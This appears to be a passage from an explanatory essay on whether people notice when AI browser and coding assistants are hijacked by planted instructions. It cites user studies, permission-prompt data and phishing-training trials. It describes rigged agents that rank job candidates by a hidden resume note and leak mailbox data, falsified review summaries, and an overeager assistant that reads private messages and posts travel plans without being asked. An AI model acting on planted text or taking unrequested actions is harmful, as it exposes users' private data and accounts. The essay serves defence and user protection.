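People miss visible text too. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) tested 39 people and six AI agents on the same altered web pages, and 97.4% of the people consented to malicious privacy policies. This is an extreme case because hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

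An inspection also goes out of date if someone posts a new comment before Nora clicks the button. In a demonstration for *Mind the Web* (2025), the planted text was a comment submitted to an existing website.

### People working with hijacked assistants

The most direct evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 303 people, most of them frequent users of AI. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with an AI agent that the researchers had rigged. One agent ranked job candidates according to a hidden note in a resume, and another leaked private information from a mailbox. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

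Participants received one of three warnings. Those shown a disclaimer at the start noticed a problem 8.6% of the time, and only 2.7% correctly described the attack. Only 24% noticed the disclaimer itself. Participants noticed a problem 20.0% of the time with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% of the time with an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious.

The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the mailbox task. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

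The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences in rates between the warnings are less certain than the finding that rates were generally low. The alert also had an advantage that a real browser may lack, because the researchers had planted the attacks themselves, while a browser has to detect an attack before it can interrupt anyone.

### Believing a false summary

If an assistant can only write text, users protect themselves by noticing when the text is wrong. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products they might buy for a friend. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after the reviews themselves, and gave their opinion at each stage. The researchers created negative summaries by turning the praise in real Amazon summaries into criticism.

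The summaries changed people's opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Summaries had the most influence when people read them before the reviews, as someone who clicks "summarize" usually does. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

However, the reviews had about as much influence when they came second, and they could displace a first impression from the summary. This supports the advice to check a summary against the page. But everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, while Nora would have to go back to the thread after she seemed to have her answer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links.

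Trust ratings add little evidence. Cohen reports that users rate AI summaries 7.2 out of 10 for trustworthiness and raw web content 4.1, but credits these figures to "user studies" without citing any. The rating in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) has a known source. Users of a literature review tool rated their trust in its unchecked summaries and reports at 3.02 out of 5, but the group was small and specialized, and their answers varied widely.

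Trust in AI may matter more for some summaries than for others. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries emphasizing harms had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more.

### Watching an agent browse

Supervision protects people against some tricks much better than others. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, doing eight more. Each website contained one manipulative feature. While watching, people could pause a recording or skip the rest to reject what the agent was doing.

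People avoided harmful preselected options 33.3% of the time when they worked alone and 80.0% of the time when they supervised Operator. They avoided disguised information, the feature most like a planted instruction, only 20.0% of the time alone and 33.3% as supervisors. Supervisors tended to follow the agent's path and pay less attention to the rest of the page.

Some of the improvement was due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it did best in their earlier tests and often stopped to ask for confirmation. Each rate is also based on only about a dozen people.

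### A comparison with permission prompts

There is more evidence about coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve them without reading.

A better test involved 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful because they weren't risking their own projects, but low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

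People describe their own behavior more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

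Users would probably also pay less attention over time to browser assistants that ask about every step. But these requests would be easier to judge than commands, because most people can understand a request to post a comment on Reddit. People may also think more carefully about questions that are rare and meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

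*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language requests on people who didn't work in software. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved 40.3% of those. About a third let the assistant read private messages, and a fifth let it post publicly that they were traveling.

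Yan's assistant was overeager rather than hijacked. Some of its extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, could seem helpful. Posting a login code on Reddit would look stranger, but an attacker could still try to make a harmful action look like part of the task.

### A comparison with phishing training

Employers have spent years teaching staff to recognize phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, and the organization sent everyone a fake phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked the link saw their assigned training or, in the control group, an error page.

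Phishing training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions lasted 10 seconds or less, and employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than the others. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In a typical month of the study, about 10% of employees clicked, but by the end more than 56% had clicked at least once. If every employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, we would expect 57% (1 − 0.9^8) to click at least once. The comparison is rough because some emails fooled far more people than others, but it suggests that the problem was not confined to a few careless employees.

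Other trials offer little encouragement. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that 801 employees who received training fell for two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in a control group of about the same size. Its follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), warned that training can cause misunderstandings and overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, the follow-up found a small benefit from training, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked equally well. The benefit may therefore have come more from being reminded of the threat than from what the training taught.

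Watching for planted instructions is like watching for phishing, because people have to stay alert during ordinary work, when nearly everything they see is harmless. But training people to spot planted instructions looks even less promising than training them to spot phishing. A phishing email has to persuade a person and may contain clues, while a planted instruction only has to affect the assistant and may be invisible. Teaching people to recognize a comment section should be easier, since forums aren't disguised, but they would still have to remember the rule when they wanted a summary.

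### Warnings and workplace rules

There is some hope that people will respond to good design even when lessons fail. When someone tries to open a suspected phishing site, browsers already show a warning that covers the page and makes it easier to leave than to continue. In their review of earlier research, Salerno and colleagues note that how browsers present warnings affects how people respond, although repeated exposure can reduce attention. Presentation also mattered in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where participants noticed problems about three times as often with an interrupting alert as with a disclaimer.

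A phishing warning works partly because it is rare and usually right. Warnings from a filter for planted instructions would mostly be false alarms, because real attacks are rare. A browser could instead warn users about every page with comments, without having to detect attacks, but regular forum readers would see the warning many times a day and learn to click past it.

Organizations can enforce a rule without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic describes how Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An employer could use similar controls to keep an assistant out of company accounts. Home users like Nora don't have an administrator to do this for them.

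Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington warn that even savvy users should not rely on these systems. The experiment with rigged agents supports them. Technical professionals who saw the disclaimer noticed a problem 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for other participants. The gap is too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing problems, but there is no sign that it helps. Confident participants did no better, at 8.0% compared with 8.9% for the rest.

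Better warnings could therefore reduce harm, but even with the best warning in that experiment, people missed the problem three times out of four, so better warnings are a weak reason to give an assistant access to a mailbox.

### Deciding once

Some precautions need a decision at every page, while others mostly need one at setup:

| Precaution | When the user decides | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
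| Use the assistant only in a separate profile | Once | The user signs in to email there |
| Disconnect email and files from the assistant | Once | The user reconnects them for one task and forgets |
| Turn off memory and browser actions | Once for each setting | The user turns them on and leaves them on |
| Avoid pages that strangers can edit | At every page | The user forgets or misjudges the page |
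| Review sensitive actions | At every request | The user approves out of habit |
| Check claims against the page | After every summary | The user stops when a summary sounds right |

If Nora summarizes 200 threads a year and remembers to take a precaution 95% of the time, she would still be unprotected on ten of them. A setting that stays in place would cover all 200, including those she opens when tired or in a hurry.

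A separate profile is a one-time precaution only if the assistant is unavailable in her ordinary one. If it is available in both, she has to remember to choose the right window every time. It is safer to turn the assistant off in the profile where she reads her mail and use it only in a profile that isn't signed in to any accounts. She would still have to open threads there to get a summary, but if she forgot, she would get no summary and her mailbox would stay safe.

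People don't always take the chance to decide in advance. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the simulated day, when they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, their rules and answers blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, but the rules clearly gave less protection than people might expect.

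A one-time choice can also remove protection permanently. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. People who are tired of interruptions may do the same in a browser. A one-time precaution is therefore more likely to last if it doesn't interrupt them.
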